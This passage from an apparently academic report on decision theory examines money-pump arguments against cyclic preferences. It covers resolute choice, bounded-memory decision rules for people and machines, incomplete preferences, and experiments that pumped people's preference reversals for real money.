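| It revises its preferences | It now prefers A | The new ranking |
| It loses the ability to deviate | It can't accept C | Nothing, if something outside it blocks the trade |
| It has a second-order preference for steadfastness | It prefers C, but its wish to be steadfast wins | The plan and one general preference |
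| It counts plan-keeping as part of the outcome | It prefers "A, plan kept" to "C, plan broken" | The plan and a ranking of more detailed outcomes |

Gustafsson considers it irrational for an agent to act against its preference at the moment of choice, because its preferences already reflect everything it cares about. Gauthier could reply that the agent is better off with A than with A−, which it would have ended up with without the plan. But that comparison mattered at node 1. At node 3 the agent is choosing between A and C, and it prefers C.

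This objection is weaker against an agent that has no time to compare A and C. Such an agent still prefers C in Gustafsson's dispositional sense. But it may have a good reason not to make the comparison, and then it refuses C without having judged that C is better. Once it has made that judgement, lack of time no longer excuses refusing C.

An agent that revises its preferences to fit its plan doesn't need to remember the plan. If it comes to rank A above A−, B and C, it has no reason to trade A for any of them. Rabinowicz reads McClennen's 1990 book as describing this kind of agent. If the agent plans to trade twice in the Standard pump and stop at B, it starts out preferring A− to B, but its commitment to the plan has reversed that preference by the time it holds B. McClennen later suggested that a full explanation would probably combine revision with the loss of options and with second-order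 preferences, but he admitted, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory."

An agent that revises its preferences to escape a money pump has conceded the argument, because it keeps A only by giving up its preference for C. With its new ranking, it would keep A even without resolve. A defender of cyclic preferences has to show that an agent can keep them without losing money. Gustafsson counts such revisions as a victory for money-pump arguments. He isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously, because people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have accepted the argument's point.

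If the agent gave up its cyclic preferences only until the offers stopped, as a defender might suggest, it would have to store its old preferences as well as its new ones, and an exploiter could wait for the old ones to return. The agent would also need a reason to return to preferences that it must set aside whenever acting on them would cost it money.

This objection depends only on which preferences the agent has when it refuses C, so limited deliberation doesn't weaken it. A limited agent may never have compared C with A, but if it would have ranked C higher on comparing them, its preferences were already cyclic on Gustafsson's account.

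Gustafsson also argues that revising one's preferences is an extra option that should appear in the decision tree. One can then attach a penalty to revising, and a large enough penalty will stop the agent from doing it. Such a penalty is realistic for a limited agent, since ranking options again takes effort. But if the penalty is smaller than what the exploiter charges, the agent should revise.

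An agent that loses the ability to deviate may not need memory. The ropes would have held Odysseus even if he had forgotten why he was tied up. Gustafsson objects that merely adopting a plan doesn't usually remove one's ability to break it. If the agent does have a way to bind itself, that is also an extra option that the original problem didn't include. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent can still deviate at each step, and he takes this as a reason to count resolute choice as a genuine strategy within the original problem.

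A limited agent might be able to accept C but unable to work out in time whether it should. A machine might be unable to accept C at all. The point about ability doesn't apply to such a machine, but the machine isn't facing the Upfront pump either.

The fourth agent wants C but also wants to be steadfast, or not to be exploited, and the second desire is stronger. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences, which already include any desire to honour its commitments. If the agent cares more about steadfastness than about getting C, then overall it prefers to keep A. His point concerns what the agent prefers, however it stores the preference. It therefore also applies to an agent with little memory, which may find it easier to store one general desire for steadfastness than to adjust its ranking for every plan.

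The remaining approach treats the agent's history as part of each outcome. Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children makes this look reasonable. She doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them herself. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother then prefers to give her the treat, although she had no preference between the children beforehand, so an outcome that can no longer happen seems to affect what she should do.

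Gustafsson attributes her preference to a concern for fairness, which makes a treat given fairly a different outcome from one given unfairly. He sees no comparable reason to care about sticking to a plan, because by node 3 the agent's reasons for adopting it no longer apply, and having adopted it isn't itself a reason to follow it. He rejects a basic preference against being pumped on similar grounds. In the Standard pump, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost by node 3. He argues that the agent should also regard A as lost at node 1 of the Upfront pump, even if nothing is sunk yet, because it can already predict that it will take B if it refuses to pay.

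An agent that has to plan ahead often has a further reason to keep a plan. Suppose the professor has decided to stay in his present post and has rented a house near the university. If he now accepts another contract, he will have to break the lease. He can take this into account without valuing his plan for its own sake, and he may no longer prefer the other contract once the broken lease is counted as part of it. If so, his preferences over the full outcomes aren't cyclic, and the pump doesn't work on him. If the other contract is good enough to outweigh the broken lease, his preferences are still cyclic and the pump still works.

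### Plans for agents with little time

Michael Bratman's case for stable intentions doesn't depend on exploitation. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. His answer is that deliberation takes time and that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he adds that people can coordinate only if they can predict what they themselves will do.

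A plan can guide later choices while leaving most of its details open. In one of Bratman's examples, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. He has to settle that later, and his other plans narrow the options. He is meeting a friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and only has to choose between a cab and a bus.

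He would lose these benefits if he kept reconsidering whether to fly home. Bratman therefore thinks that people should normally reconsider an intention only when something prompts them to. Someone who learns that he can't carry out his intention has to reconsider it. Other news may prompt him to reconsider without obliging him to. For example, a man on his way to the theatre might learn that a string quartet is playing nearby.

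Suppose he would pay $5 to see the quartet instead of the play, but would pay $8 to avoid the time and trouble of rethinking his evening. Then it is reasonable for him to see the play, even though he would have chosen the quartet if he had thought about it. Doing this calculation every time would waste the effort it is meant to save, so he relies on habits. Bratman considers these habits reasonable if they serve his desires well enough in the long run.

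Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's plans, but an override lets some of them through. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The override therefore can't perfectly predict what deliberation would conclude. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider whenever it can tell, with almost no computation, that a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect. Someone who has booked a trip to a Broadway show might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist will play near home. After reconsidering, she may still decide that the show is better and keep the trip.

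### Leaving a question closed

At node 3 of the Upfront pump, the agent is offered C, as it expected. It has learned nothing new, so by Bratman's account it would normally not reconsider its plan, and it would keep A. This gives the agent a reason not to reconsider, but it doesn't follow that an agent that has reconsidered, and now prefers C, should still refuse.

Bratman defends only the first of these. He thinks that if it is obvious to someone that dropping a plan would be better, even allowing for the downsides of reconsidering, he must reconsider unless he has reason to distrust his own judgement. Bratman adapts this point from J. J. C. Smart's criticism of rule utilitarianism. Suppose a man keeps promises only because a rule of keeping them has good consequences, and he can see that breaking a promise he made to a dying person on a desert island would have better consequences. Smart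 thinks that keeping it would be "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman doesn't want his theory to recommend the same attitude to habits.

Bratman therefore rejects McClennen's advice to drink the toxin. By the afternoon the money is either in the account or it isn't, and drinking won't change that. McClennen argued that Bratman's own reasoning supports drinking, because a policy of not reconsidering helps a person coordinate with her future self. Bratman agrees that coordination counts in favour of such a policy, but denies that a reflective person should follow it when she can plainly see that it makes her worse off.

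By this standard, the agent at node 3 should probably take C. It can compare A and C with almost no effort, and an exploiter could ask which it would rather have. It also has no special reason to distrust its judgement, since it preferred C to A when it made the plan. Stable intentions protect an agent better when a question is hard to reopen, as when the professor would have to rearrange his whole life.

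Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises Bratman's treatment and tries to explain how following through can be rational for someone who would drop the intention if she deliberated again. He argues that when she forms an intention, she expects the story she is living out to sweep her later self along. This may explain why she doesn't stop to deliberate, but it is less helpful to someone who has already stopped to deliberate.

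In one concession to resolute choice, Bratman conjectures that McClennen's approach may suit a planning machine. Its engineers can give it whatever strategy works best in the long run, even one that makes it keep plans it would obviously gain by dropping. They avoid Smart's problem because they only have to justify the rule, not follow it. But a machine that could ask what its own rules were for would be in the same position as a reflective person.

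### Judging the choices or the preferences

An agent that can't stick to a plan may still choose rationally at every step. Rabinowicz observes that self-control varies between people, tends to weaken over longer periods and can improve with training. He thinks it is desirable but denies that rationality requires it. In his view, the rationality of actions is a local requirement, not a global one. Whether someone decides rationally now depends on her present beliefs and values, and her ability to control her later decisions matters only as a fact she has to take into account. Sobel (2001) agrees in *Money Pumps* that being incapable of resolute choice is a misfortune, not a fault.

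Rabinowicz suggests that an agent consider only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, an approach he calls wise choice. An agent with strong resolve can include the plan to refuse every offer, and it keeps A. An agent without that resolve has to leave the plan out, so it may pay for A−, even though both agents have judged correctly what they can do.

He also denies that being exploitable proves an agent's preferences are irrational, because an attitude can have good grounds and bad consequences. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her overnight into giving some hypothesis a probability of 1/2. She thinks that if this happens, the hypothesis will really have a probability of 3/4. A bookmaker can exploit her with three bets.

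1. Today he sells her a $1 ticket that pays $5 if she ends up with the brainwashed belief.
2. Today he also sells her a $15 ticket that pays $20 if the hypothesis is true. He will refund it if she doesn't end up with that belief.
3. Tomorrow, if she does, he buys back the $15 ticket for $10.

Each price is fair by her beliefs at the time, but she loses $1 whatever happens. Refusing today's tickets doesn't protect her if the bookmaker will come back regardless. If she has the brainwashed belief tomorrow, she will sell him a ticket for $10 that she now thinks is worth $15. So even without today's tickets she expects to lose $1 on average, and a small bonus is enough to make her buy them. Yet it seems reasonable for her to distrust a belief that comes from brainwashing.

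Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, because an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its preferences to get worse. He offers a married couple as another comparison. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. They own A together, and each can trade without the other's consent. She swaps A for C, he swaps C for B, and she swaps B for A−. Neither has cyclic preferences, and Rabinowicz thinks each can act rationally even though they lose money together. He sees a single person's choices at different times in much the same way.

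Gustafsson considers the objection that paying for A− isn't irrational, because at node 1 the agent can't make its later self keep A. He agrees that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences. But he is criticizing the preferences, not the payment, and he points out that the agent can't secure A because its preferences are cyclic.

His reply to Brian Hedden, who compares an agent's successive selves to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, also applies to the couple. The players want different things, whereas the agent's selves share the same preferences and know what the earlier ones did, so one would expect them to coordinate. The couple's loss likewise comes from disagreement, which can't explain the agent's loss in the Upfront pump.

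The agent may still have good reasons for its cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz borrows an example from George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. A buyer can see that box A has a nicer red ball than B, that B has a nicer blue ball than C, and that C has a nicer green ball than A. She can't see any other difference between the boxes, so she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

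She could learn more by comparing all three boxes. The red in C looks the same as both of the other reds, but she can tell those two apart, so C's red must lie between them. Gustafsson uses a similar indirect comparison to distinguish cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. By this reasoning, A has a slightly nicer red than C, and B has slightly nicer blue and green balls than A. In every pair, each box is now better than the other in at least one colour, so her original reason for the cycle no longer applies. She could keep the cycle by deciding that only differences she can see directly matter in a decoration. Rabinowicz's view allows that she could then be both rational and exploitable. Gustafsson would tell her to find another way to rank the boxes.

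## Simple rules in place of a full policy

An agent that can stick to a plan still has to find one. A complete plan, or global policy, fixes the choice at every node the agent could reach. If an exploiter makes twenty offers and each answer can affect what comes next, the tree has 1,048,575 choice nodes. "Refuse everything" is a much shorter policy, but it also turns down good offers. An agent that can neither compute nor store a complete policy may do better with a rule that uses only a little information at each choice.

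### A spending limit

The easiest rule to follow is a budget. (The analysis of this rule and of the ban on buying things back is original to this report.) Suppose the professor decides never to spend more than L on contracts, and each trade costs s. He only has to count his payments, from none up to L/s, so he needs

L/s + 1

memory states. With a limit of $60 and a price of $20, he needs four states, for $0, $20, $40 and $60 spent, and these fit into 2 bits. A limit of $10,000 at the same price takes 501 states, or 9 bits.

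The dean can still take the whole $60. The professor goes around the cycle once, gets contract A back, and then refuses to pay for C again because he has reached his limit. With a limit of $40 he would have stopped at B, and with a limit of $20 he would have stopped at C, which he prefers to A even after paying for it.

A limit helps more when the possible loss is large. In the long version of the Upfront pump, an agent that reasons back through every offer pays $1,000,000.02 to keep A. With a limit of $1.02, the agent can't accept the early offers, so it waits until the price of A falls to $1.02 and pays that.

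The cap works whatever the agent's preferences are and however little it knows about future offers. But the counter includes sensible purchases as well as payments to an exploiter. Once the professor has spent his $60, he has to turn down a post he would gladly have paid $1,000 for. If he renews the limit every month, the dean can take up to $60 from him each month. The dean could ask for extra teaching instead of money, and then the professor would need a second counter.

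### Never buying back

A rule aimed more directly at the cycle forbids the agent from paying for anything it holds or has held. The rule needs one bit per item to record whether the agent has ever held it, so a thousand items take 1,000 bits, about as much as a sentence of text.

The table shows where an agent with cyclic preferences ends up if it follows this rule and otherwise chooses as before.

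| Pump | Agent that sees one choice at a time | Agent that sees the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | B | A |
| Upfront | C | B |
| Repeated Offers | B | B |

In the Standard pump, the myopic agent swaps A for C and C for B, but it can't pay to return to A, so it stops at B. The agent with foresight knows that it would stop at B, and it prefers A to B, so it never starts. In the Upfront pump, the exploiter first offers to sell A to an agent that already holds it, so the agent refuses. No agent in the table ends with A−.

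The dean does better against this rule because he charges for every trade. The professor pays $20 for C and $20 for B, then refuses to pay for A. He ends up with B and $40 less. This doesn't count as exploitation in the money-pump sense, but he would rather have kept A.

The dean can also get around the rule. After collecting the $40, he can offer A back for free. The professor prefers A to B and isn't paying to get it back, so he accepts and ends up with A and $40 less. To prevent this, the professor could refuse to take back anything he has given up, even for free. With n items, he would then make at most n − 1 trades and could never return to a worse version of his first contract. But he would also have to refuse A with a $100 bonus. To distinguish the two offers, he would have to remember how much money he had when he last held A, which takes a number for each item instead of one bit.

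All these versions depend on the professor being able to recognise an item. If the dean can keep drawing up contracts that differ from A only in the wording of a clause, the professor will find no record of having held the new one. Grouping similar contracts would protect him, but he would miss some trades between contracts that differ in a way he cares about.

A ban on buying back, like some forms of resolute choice, can require an agent to refuse an option it prefers. At node 3 of the Standard pump, for example, the agent must keep B even though it prefers A−. Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preference therefore applies, except perhaps to an agent that checks its record before comparing the options.

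### Self-regulation

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) defends a rule called self-regulation, which restrains the agent only where a trade could lead to trouble later. As Gustafsson describes it, the agent compares all the outcomes it can still reach. If possible, it avoids any move that could lead, through its own permitted choices, to an outcome it would not have picked from that set.

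In the Upfront pump, the agent can reach A, A−, B and C. Schwartz's rule allows it to choose any of these except A−. It refuses the opening offer because it will then end with B or C. The same reasoning protects it in the Standard and Repeated Offers pumps, where taking C at the start could lead to A−. The agent doesn't have to remember or follow a plan. At node 3 of the Upfront pump, it takes C, just as any agent with its preferences would.

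The rule does require foresight. The agent has to know the decision tree, list every ending and predict which choices it will permit itself later. If it can see only one choice at a time, it compares just two endings and picks the one it prefers. Self-regulation then makes no difference, and the Standard pump exploits this agent like any other myopic one.

Gustafsson traces a similar idea to Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001), which formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and adds a requirement called maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both demands while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions, so on their analysis the threat of being pumped is not enough by itself to make an agent consistent. They recover something like standard theory only by adding two more conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that the agent chooses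 as if from a ranking and obeys the sure-thing principle, which says that if an agent would prefer one option to another whether or not some event occurs, it prefers that option before it knows.

Gustafsson's main objection is that the two-step argument for paying in the Upfront pump also applies to a self-regulating agent, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent regulates itself.

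Ahmed replies that the agent avoids exploitation even if the argument shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he wants to know whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. Avoiding exploitation matters much more to someone designing an agent that they want to keep its money. Ahmed also suggests that an agent should take its later choices as given and make a move whose result it would have chosen from all the available sequences. Gustafsson answers that this principle is practically the same as self-regulation, so it assumes the point in dispute. He adds that an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory can follow Ahmed's principle and backward induction together.

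John Cantwell's money pump works against self-regulation in a different way, by leaving the agent no good move. The agent first picks one of three branches and then chooses between two options. Its preferences are A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ B− ≻ C ≻ C− ≻ A.

| Branch | Options | Agent takes | What it could have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− or B | A− | A, on branch 3 |
| 2 | B− or C | B− | B, on branch 1 |
| 3 | C− or A | C− | C, on branch 2 |

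The agent pays for something it could have had for free, whichever branch it picks. But Ahmed points out that the scheme isn't clearly profitable. The exploiter can't predict the branch, so he may have to hand over B or C to an agent that started with A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz observe that the agent may also end with something it prefers to what it started with. Gustafsson accepts that the scheme fails. He doesn't want to call an agent irrational merely for ending with A− when A was available, because clearly rational preferences would then count as irrational in some infinite series of trades.

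He therefore builds another pump in which the exploiter risks nothing. The agent holds a ticket for a draw that gives it A, B or C with equal probability. Suppose each minus sign stands for a dollar. The exploiter offers to replace the ticket with one worth a dollar less whatever the result. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers a swap for $2.

| Result of the draw | Ticket kept for free | Ticket after paying $1 now | Holding after the $2 swap |
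|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | C−− |
| 2 | B | B− | A−− |
| 3 | C | C− | B−− |

After the draw, the agent would accept the swap in every case, since it prefers C−− to A, A−− to B and B−− to C. So it will end up with an equal chance of each contract whether or not it pays $1 now, but it will be $1 poorer if it pays and $2 poorer if it refuses. It would have chosen neither outcome if it could simply have kept the ticket. Self-regulation can't rule out both paying and refusing, so the agent pays the dollar.

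This assumes that the agent compares tickets by the overall chance of each contract. If it compares them result by result instead, it prefers the last column to the first in every row. Gustafsson notes that the two ways of comparing contradict each other for an agent with these preferences, so anyone who accepts both principles must reject the preferences. A defender of cyclic preferences who kept only the result-by-result comparison would have to prefer an equal chance of three contracts with $2 less to the same chances without that loss, which is hard to believe of anyone who cares about money.

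### Choosing a machine in advance

An agent might do all its planning before the first choice by selecting a procedure, which it then follows. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, develop this approach by either reducing the agent's payoff according to how much computation it uses or limiting the number of states in the machine that makes its choices.

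Their first example shows why it matters whether the agent chooses a procedure before or after seeing the input. An agent is asked whether a number is prime. It gets $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. If it picked a program after seeing the number, the best program would print the correct answer immediately, but the agent doesn't know which program that is. To choose sensibly, it has to rely on its beliefs about how accurate and fast different programs are. It may prefer a quick test that is usually right, and pass when the test takes too long.

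Halpern and colleagues study how machines with few states handle a problem in which the world switches at random between good and bad times. In each round the machine can play safe, which earns nothing, or take a risk, which gains in good times and loses in bad ones. It never sees its payoff. It gets a signal only when it takes the risk, and the signal gives some evidence of whether times are good or bad.

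The machine has a row of states numbered from 0. The agent plays safe in state 0 and takes the risk in every other state. In each round it spends in state 0, it has a fixed chance of moving to state 1 and trying again. A strong good signal can move it up a state and a strong bad signal can move it down, but it ignores weaker signals.

In one simulation, the times switched between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round, and the risky action yielded 1 or −1. The strong good signal came with probability 0.4 in good times and 0.1 in bad times, and these probabilities were reversed for the strong bad signal.

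| Agent | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Plays at random, or always makes the same choice | 0 |
| Machine with 2 states | More than 0.15 |
| Machine with 5 states | More than 0.4 |
| Agent told the truth in every round | 0.5 |

A five-state machine, which needs 3 bits of memory, can therefore earn more than four-fifths of what a perfectly informed agent could. Halpern and colleagues also prove that the average payoff approaches the perfectly informed agent's as the number of states grows, if the times change rarely enough. They could not work out the best machine of each size for this problem, so a different five-state machine might earn more.

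*Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) adapts the machine to agents that do see their payoffs. A reward of 2 counts as the good signal and a reward of 0 as the bad one. *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (Liu and Halpern, 2020) uses a similar machine to choose among slot machines. It sets expectations and keeps playing a slot machine as long as the slot machine meets them. With enough states it plays almost optimally, and its performance declines gradually as the number of states shrinks.

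### Why the best machine looks inconsistent

To an observer, the five-state agent could easily seem not to know what it wants. It carries on after a bad signal in state 4 but stops after the same signal in state 1, and later it starts again although it has learned nothing in the meantime. Its behavior also depends on the order of the signals. If an agent in state 1 sees a good signal and then a bad one, it returns to state 1 and keeps taking the risk, but if the bad signal comes first, it stops and never sees the good one.

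Each of these habits has a use. The agent's state is its only record of the evidence, so its response to a signal has to depend on that state. If it never tried the risky action at random, a single run of bad signals would leave it in state 0 forever.

Andrea Wilson has characterised the best machine for a related problem, which Halpern and colleagues also describe. The world is either good or bad and never changes, and the agent gives a single verdict when the signals stop. They can stop after any round but are unlikely to stop soon. The best machine again has its states in a row and ignores all but two signals. It very rarely leaves either end of the row. Suppose two agents use such a machine with states 0 to 4, where 0 means confidence that the world is good and 4 means confidence that it is bad. One starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. The world is bad, but the first signals suggest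 it is good, and the agents move to states 0 and 1. When the evidence turns, the first agent may stay in state 0 while the second moves to state 4, so they give opposite verdicts after seeing the same signals. A machine that left its end states easily would avoid this, but a few misleading signals could then undo a long run of accurate ones, because the machine has no further state in which to record that the run was long.

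Tossing a coin can also partly replace memory. Chatterjee and Hu (2021), in *Learning with Limited Memory*, study an agent that chooses when to stop gathering evidence, although waiting reduces its payoff. In one version, a single bad signal is conclusive, while good signals only build confidence gradually. For example, a woman testing a used car might reject it after one fault but want to buy it after ten drives without a fault. Counting the drives takes ten memory states. With one state, she can buy after each good drive with a probability of one in ten, so that if no fault appears she waits ten drives on average. Chatterjee and Hu prove that an agent with one such state can get arbitrarily close to the best possible payoff if it is patient enough. It also outperforms an agent that has several more states but never randomises.

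Chatterjee and Hu also find that a limited agent may do best to treat different situations alike. If the good and bad signals are almost equally strong, then in the best machine one exactly cancels the other, even when the agent could use a larger machine. They compare this to Benjamin Franklin's advice to list the pros and cons of a decision and strike out those of about equal weight.

These results limit what one can infer from an agent's behaviour. Halpern and colleagues conclude that actions which seem irrational may be rational responses to limited resources. It would be unfair to criticise a five-state agent for stopping after one bad signal unless another five-state machine would have done better overall. The best machine also meets a condition that Chatterjee and Hu adapt from Piccione and Rubinstein's work on imperfect recall. Given the beliefs associated with its current state,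 the agent can't gain by changing only its present move.

These results don't defend cyclic preferences, because the agents in these models always want a higher payoff and only their behaviour looks erratic. An agent with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A has no average payoff to maximise, so one can't say which machine would be best for it. How well a machine performs also depends on how accurately its designer described the world. For example, an exploiter who controlled the signals could send a good one whenever the five-state agent was about to stop, and the agent would keep taking the risk in bad times.

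### Choosing where preferences are silent

An agent with incomplete preferences needs a rule for a different reason. Its preferences don't conflict, but they leave some choices open. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) therefore divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how an agent ranks its options, and implementation theory, which covers how it acts when its ranking doesn't settle the choice. The paper defends two kinds of policy for such cases. A conservative agent keeps what it has. A coherently arbitrary agent may choose as it likes the first time, but then treats that choice as a precedent.

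Suppose the woman with the Fabergé egg swaps it for her wedding album. Under the policy of following precedents, she now acts as if she preferred the album to the egg. She prefers the egg to the egg with a dollar less, so she must also choose the album over the egg with a dollar less, and she turns down the dealer's second offer. Her precedent also rules out swapping back to the egg at no charge, which a rule that only kept track of what she had turned down would allow.

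The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* compares these policies in a simulation. Each good has two features, and an agent prefers one good to another only if it is better on both. Each agent holds two goods and gets 50 offers to replace one of them. In every run, two agents receive the same offers but follow different policies. One agent does better if its goods can be paired with the other's so that each is at least as good as its counterpart and one is better. In a million runs, agents that followed precedents often did better than agents that chose at random, and in 0.34 per cent of runs they did better than agents that kept the status quo. They never did worse than either.

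That small advantage disappears when the agents forget. With a 1 per cent chance of losing each precedent in each round, keeping the status quo sometimes gives a better result than following precedents. With a 10 per cent chance, its advantage is much larger. An agent with an unreliable memory therefore seems better off keeping what it has. It could also combine the two policies by refusing any swap that neither its preferences nor its precedents require. According to the supplement, the combined policy was less sensitive to forgetting in further simulations.

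The supplement also suggests a way to store precedents in two numbers. Suppose the agent acts as if the second feature had weight w and the first had weight 1 − w, but hasn't settled on a value for w between 0 and 1. It chooses a good with features (0.6, 0.3) over one with (0.4, 0.7). This makes sense only if w is at most 1/3, so the agent now stores the range from 0 to 1/3. If it later chooses between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8), it takes the first, which scores higher for every w in that range. Each arbitrary choice can narrow the range further.

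People seem to be conservative when they are unsure what something is worth to them. In an experiment with a pictured university mug, students who imagined owning it said on average that they would sell it for anything above $11.23, while others would buy it for anything below $7.02. Economists call this gap the endowment effect and usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. But a gap also appeared among students who owned nothing and only had to choose between the mug and some money. They would take the money if it was more than $9.50 and the mug if the money was less than $7.36. Loss aversion doesn't obviously explain this second gap, but a reluctance to commit when preferences are unclear would explain both. The gap was about twice as wide when students imagined trading, so ownership may still play a part, although the difference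 between the gaps was not statistically significant.

Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, claims more broadly that an agent with a policy of keeping the status quo can always violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off. His claim about transitivity concerns intransitive sequences of choices, not cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences regards each swap round the cycle as an improvement, so the policy, which applies only to unranked options, gives it no reason to refuse.

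### The rules compared

In the table, the three cyclic pumps are the Standard, Upfront and Repeated Offers pumps. The Single-Souring pump is the one where the dealer sells the woman her own egg.

| Rule | What the agent must store | What it must foresee | Pumps it stops | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A count of payments: 2 bits for $60 at $20 a trade | Nothing | None for certain, but it caps the total loss | Good purchases once it reaches the limit |
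| No buying back | One bit per item | Nothing | The three cyclic pumps and Single-Souring, but not a dean who charges earlier and returns the item free | Purchases of things it has good reason to want back |
| Self-regulation | Nothing about the past | The whole tree and its own later choices | The three cyclic pumps, but not Gustafsson's pump with the draw | Trades it wants now that could lead to a bad ending |
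| Resolute plan to refuse everything | One instruction | Nothing | The three cyclic pumps and Single-Souring | Every good offer |
| Machine chosen in advance | Its current state: 3 bits for five states | Nothing while it acts, but its designer must know the environment | No guarantee | Less than a fifth of the best possible payoff in the simulation by Halpern and colleagues |
| Keeping the status quo unless an offer is better | Nothing | Nothing | Single-Souring | Gains that require a swap between unranked options |
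| Remembering refused options | The best refused option of each kind | Nothing in a swap sequence | Single-Souring | Swaps to anything worse than an option it has refused |
| Following precedents | Past choices, or two numbers | Nothing | Single-Souring, while the record lasts | The freedom to settle the same question differently later |

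## How much inconsistent choosers lose

A spending limit or a ban on buying things back helps only an agent that someone would otherwise exploit. The exploiters described so far are deans and dealers in hypothetical examples. Economists have also run money pumps on real people and used purchase records to calculate how much an exploiter could have taken.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

The experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1971. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a typical pair of bets. The P bet wins $4 in 35 cases out of 36 and otherwise loses $1. The $ bet wins $16 in 11 cases out of 36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose the P bet over the $ bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

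Suppose a woman prefers the P bet to the $ bet but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for $5, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with. If we take her prices at face value, her answers form a cycle, since she ranks the P bet above the $ bet, the $ bet above $4, and $4 above the P bet.

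Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran this pump for real money. According to Braga, each participant chose between the bets in six pairs and then priced all twelve bets. The experimenters told participants that they might make any trade that fitted these answers, but didn't mention the pump. In the groups they pumped, the experimenters took each participant through one round of trades for every pair she had reversed on. Everyone then repeated the whole experiment.

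| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average size, first run | Average size, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The size of a reversal is the difference between the two prices, which is also the amount a participant loses in one round of the pump. Multiplying the averages gives an estimated loss of about $7.90 per pumped participant in the first run and $2.80 in the second. These are large losses for bets with expected values between $1 and $4.

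Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a pump has exploited them. But practice probably helped too, because the participants who weren't pumped also improved. By the same rough calculation, a pump would have taken about $9.10 from each of them in the first run and $5.70 in the second. The pumped group also started with more reversals than the other group and ended with almost as many, so the pump may have caused only part of the fall from 2.42 to 1.60.

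People learned faster when the pump was obvious. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, showed participants one pair of bets at a time and told them they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. Anyone who reversed went through a round of the pump and answered again about the same pair, repeating this until the answers were consistent. Braga reports that 29 of the 83 participants reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Five of them reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third.

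### What the participants learned

In response to evidence that people escape money pumps, Gustafsson says that anyone who changes her preferences to stop the losses has accepted the money-pump argument. This reply seems to fit these participants well, but they may not have had cyclic preferences to give up.

Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990. For each pair of bets, they fixed a sum of money, X, and had people choose between X and each bet. In 620 reversals, X fell between the person's two prices. Braga reports that only 10 per cent of these came from a cycle in the person's choices. In almost two-thirds, the person had overpriced the $ bet, choosing X over it after pricing it above X.

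Suppose the woman who priced the $ bet at $5 would rather have $4 than the bet. If the experimenter offered to sell her the bet for $5, she would presumably refuse if she could. The pump works only because she has to trade at the price she named. It therefore depends on a mismatch between how she sets prices and how she chooses, which she can fix without changing any of her choices.

Later experiments suggest that people do fix it this way. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a study in which people who had been through a money pump later avoided reversals in hypothetical choices, including choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The main change was that they put lower prices on the $ bets. In another study, hypothetical examples of money pumps had a similar effect, although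 the participants lost no money.

### When nobody runs the pump

The same mistakes cost much less when nobody sets out to exploit them. In many of these experiments, the participant names her lowest selling price for a bet and then receives a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offered amount; otherwise she plays the bet. Suppose a bet is worth $3 to her but she prices it at $5, and the offer is equally likely to be any amount up to $10. Her mistake matters only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, which happens one time in five. She then misses a gain of $1 on average, so the mistake costs her an average of 20 cents, a tenth of the $2 she would lose to a money pump. If the experimenter will carry out only one of her eighteen answers, the average cost falls to about a cent.

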